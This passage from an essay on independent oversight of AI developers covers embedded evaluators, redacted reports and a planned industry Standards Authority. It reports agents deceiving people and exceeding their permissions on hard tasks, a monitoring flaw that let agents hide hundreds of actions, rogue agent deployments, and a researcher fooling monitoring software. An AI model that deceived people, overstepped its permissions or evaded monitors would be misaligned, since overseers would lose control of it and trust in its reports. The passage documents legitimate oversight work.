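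For peer review, the narrow scope matters more than the lack of Slack access. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce's follow-up would come closest, because OpenAI plans to show Transluce how test results affect decisions to release models.

Shortly before the agreements, OpenAI fired three safety employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell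 an assessor, even one OpenAI has approved.

### Missing transcripts and redacted reports

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, carried out that investigation in the summer. OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days on site, but they spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the records of what the agents had done, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set only on the last visit, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. If they had left after two days, they would have based their findings on incomplete records.

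The three assessors also had too much material to read themselves, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood also each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. OpenAI escorted the researchers and lent them devices that never left the building. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood haven't checked the fixes.

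OpenAI got a 61-page report on this exercise, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers couldn't reveal on their own that it had done so. In June, METR (2026) had published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under stricter terms, because OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the whole post. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affected its conclusions is therefore an improvement on both arrangements.

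### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic pledged before OpenAI did to admit embedded evaluators. In September it announced that its first would be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. In October the two were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Accenture has commercial partnerships with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has business reasons to stay on good terms with the companies Faculty might assess.

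Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. It reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators until it has established a working relationship with them. Faculty could well be one of these new evaluators. An outsider would trust a first report more if the developer couldn't veto it, especially when the developer chose the evaluator.

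Separately from this program, METR studied how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. From mid-August to late October, it examined internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the speedup.

METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A competitor or journalist couldn't have discovered this without seeing the private version.

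Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the findings with Anthropic's safety framework. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that, in her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the framework's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" in progress. A peer review would have to make this kind of judgment, though Cotra was giving her own opinion rather than an official finding.

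Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean outsiders have to take METR's word for some of its most important conclusions. A second assessor with the same access could check them without making the details public.

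### METR's assessment of four developers

METR has also assessed several competitors together. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and gave it confidential information about them. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. It published the combined results in May as its first *Frontier Risk Report*.

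The developers told METR how they used and monitored agents internally. They also reported incidents in confidence and let METR read the models' reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each developer. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each developer could then approve which of its non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but had no editorial control over that report. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped METR negotiate the agreements.

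METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company had seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which agents had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

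Developers guard their models' designs closely, but each gave METR enough information about its design to establish that its best model couldn't carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that this makes it likely that a company can catch a model's bad intentions by reading its reasoning. Through METR, each developer learned that its competitors' models had this limitation without seeing their designs.

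As part of the same project, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But the software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also had access to the researcher's notes, and today's models write down their plans.

The joint report described the developers' monitoring systems as variable in quality, which doesn't reveal to competitors whose system was weakest. This protects the weakest developer from embarrassment as well as from being copied. That developer can learn what to fix from its private report, but nobody else can press it to act the way nuclear executives press a colleague whose plant gets a bad grade from INPO.

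The four developers took part voluntarily, and METR studied the danger from their agents, not whether each developer had kept its promises. Even so, the project is the best evidence so far that competing AI developers will show confidential material to the same outsider and accept a public conclusion about all of them.

### Working for several competitors

Anthropic and OpenAI fear that embedded assessors could take secrets to rivals, according to people who spoke to Reuters. Measures under discussion in October included having the developer's employees watch the assessors at work and barring assessors from being embedded at one developer while working at another. Employees might say less to an assessor if a colleague is watching. The ban on working at two developers at once would prevent assessors from comparing them directly, but assessors who later moved to another developer would still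 remember what they had learned at the first.

The bar would also require more assessors, and a cooling-off period would require more still. A team of six that spent four months at each developer could visit three a year, so two teams, or 12 people, could cover all six members of the Frontier Model Forum in a year. If assessors had to wait six months before going to the next developer, a team would need ten months per visit, and covering the same six would take five teams, or 30 people. Those numbers are only for the few questions Apollo is asking. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it was already struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Barnes used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, which shows how small the pool of assessors is.

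An assessor can also suddenly stop being neutral if one of its clients invests in it or buys it. In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepared training data for both Meta and its competitors. TIME's *How Meta’s $14 Billion Deal Upended the AI Data Industry* describes how OpenAI and Google reportedly began winding down their work with Scale soon afterward. They could stop sending new data, but Scale's employees would still know what they had already learned. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire after Goodfire had worked inside other developers, those developers would have had the same problem. A contract could require an assessor to tell its clients before it accepts an investment or takeover offer from any of them.

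Assessors can have commercial interests too. Apollo offers a monitoring product called Watcher, and its team at OpenAI will study how well OpenAI's monitors work. Apollo might use what it learns to improve Watcher, even if it never reveals anything about OpenAI.

Developers have strong influence over assessors because they control access. METR and Redwood said they stood by their report on the Hugging Face break-in and that, apart from the redactions, OpenAI's feedback hadn't led them to remove anything important to their conclusions. But they admitted that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this had affected how they wrote and edited the report. In September, more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.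 A developer could meet these demands by granting access for a fixed period that it can't cut short because of an unwelcome finding.

Results for different developers are also hard to compare. Suppose an assessor spends four months at developer A with access to the models' reasoning and finds nine problems, then spends six weeks at developer B without that access and finds two. B's count may be lower only because the assessor had less time and access there. A would look worse for being more open, which gives it a reason to offer less next time.

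Even the score from a standard test depends partly on who runs it. METR warned that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on its judgment calls in scoring. METR asked the participants in its joint assessment to answer a questionnaire, and OpenAI updated its answers for the June evaluation. The results would be easier to compare if assessors asked every developer the same questions at the same time and reported what each refused to show.

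### The planned Standards Authority

The industry could write a common set of rules for assessors. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an organization, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI said in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies tentatively plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

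The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private nonprofit that regulates US brokerage firms. Federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join it. FINRA can demand their records, fine them and expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

The AI companies had wanted federal oversight as well, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. At the end of September they were going ahead without the government and hoped to launch the Authority by the end of the year or in early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Stan (2026) points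 out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that its enforcement powers were still unclear. Without a law like the one behind FINRA, a developer that disliked the Authority's decisions could leave.

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation isn't enough for AI. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. His worry has a precedent from the 1980s, when makers of steel tubing for electrical wires packed a standards association's meeting with people who voted to keep plastic tubing out of its code. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of those manufacturers. A startup might bring a similar case if the Authority's founders wrote a testing standard that only very rich companies could afford to meet.

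Government oversight would also have offered some legal protection. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court rejected an antitrust claim over fixed brokers' fees because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. The Authority would have no such supervisor, and the dispute over an antitrust waiver hasn't produced a substitute.

The Authority could still improve reviews by commissioning them. If every developer paid it a fee, and it chose and paid the assessors, an assessor who wrote a harsh report wouldn't risk losing a client. It could also require the same minimum access and publication rights at every developer. But if the three founders controlled its board and budget, they would still influence which assessors it hired. FINRA reserves more board seats for people from outside the industry than for people in it, and the Authority would need at least that much independence.

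Holding the evidence would be riskier, because an archive of several rivals' training logs would attract spies, and one leak could expose all of them. Courts and state officials could also demand the files. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in and what the state says were dozens of other incidents, according to ITPro, and the state's lawyers would surely want any assessor's notes on them. The Authority could leave the logs with the developers and keep only the assessors' reports and digital fingerprints of the logs, which would expose any later changes. That would work only if developers had to produce the original logs on request, and the founders haven't said what the Authority could do if a developer refused.
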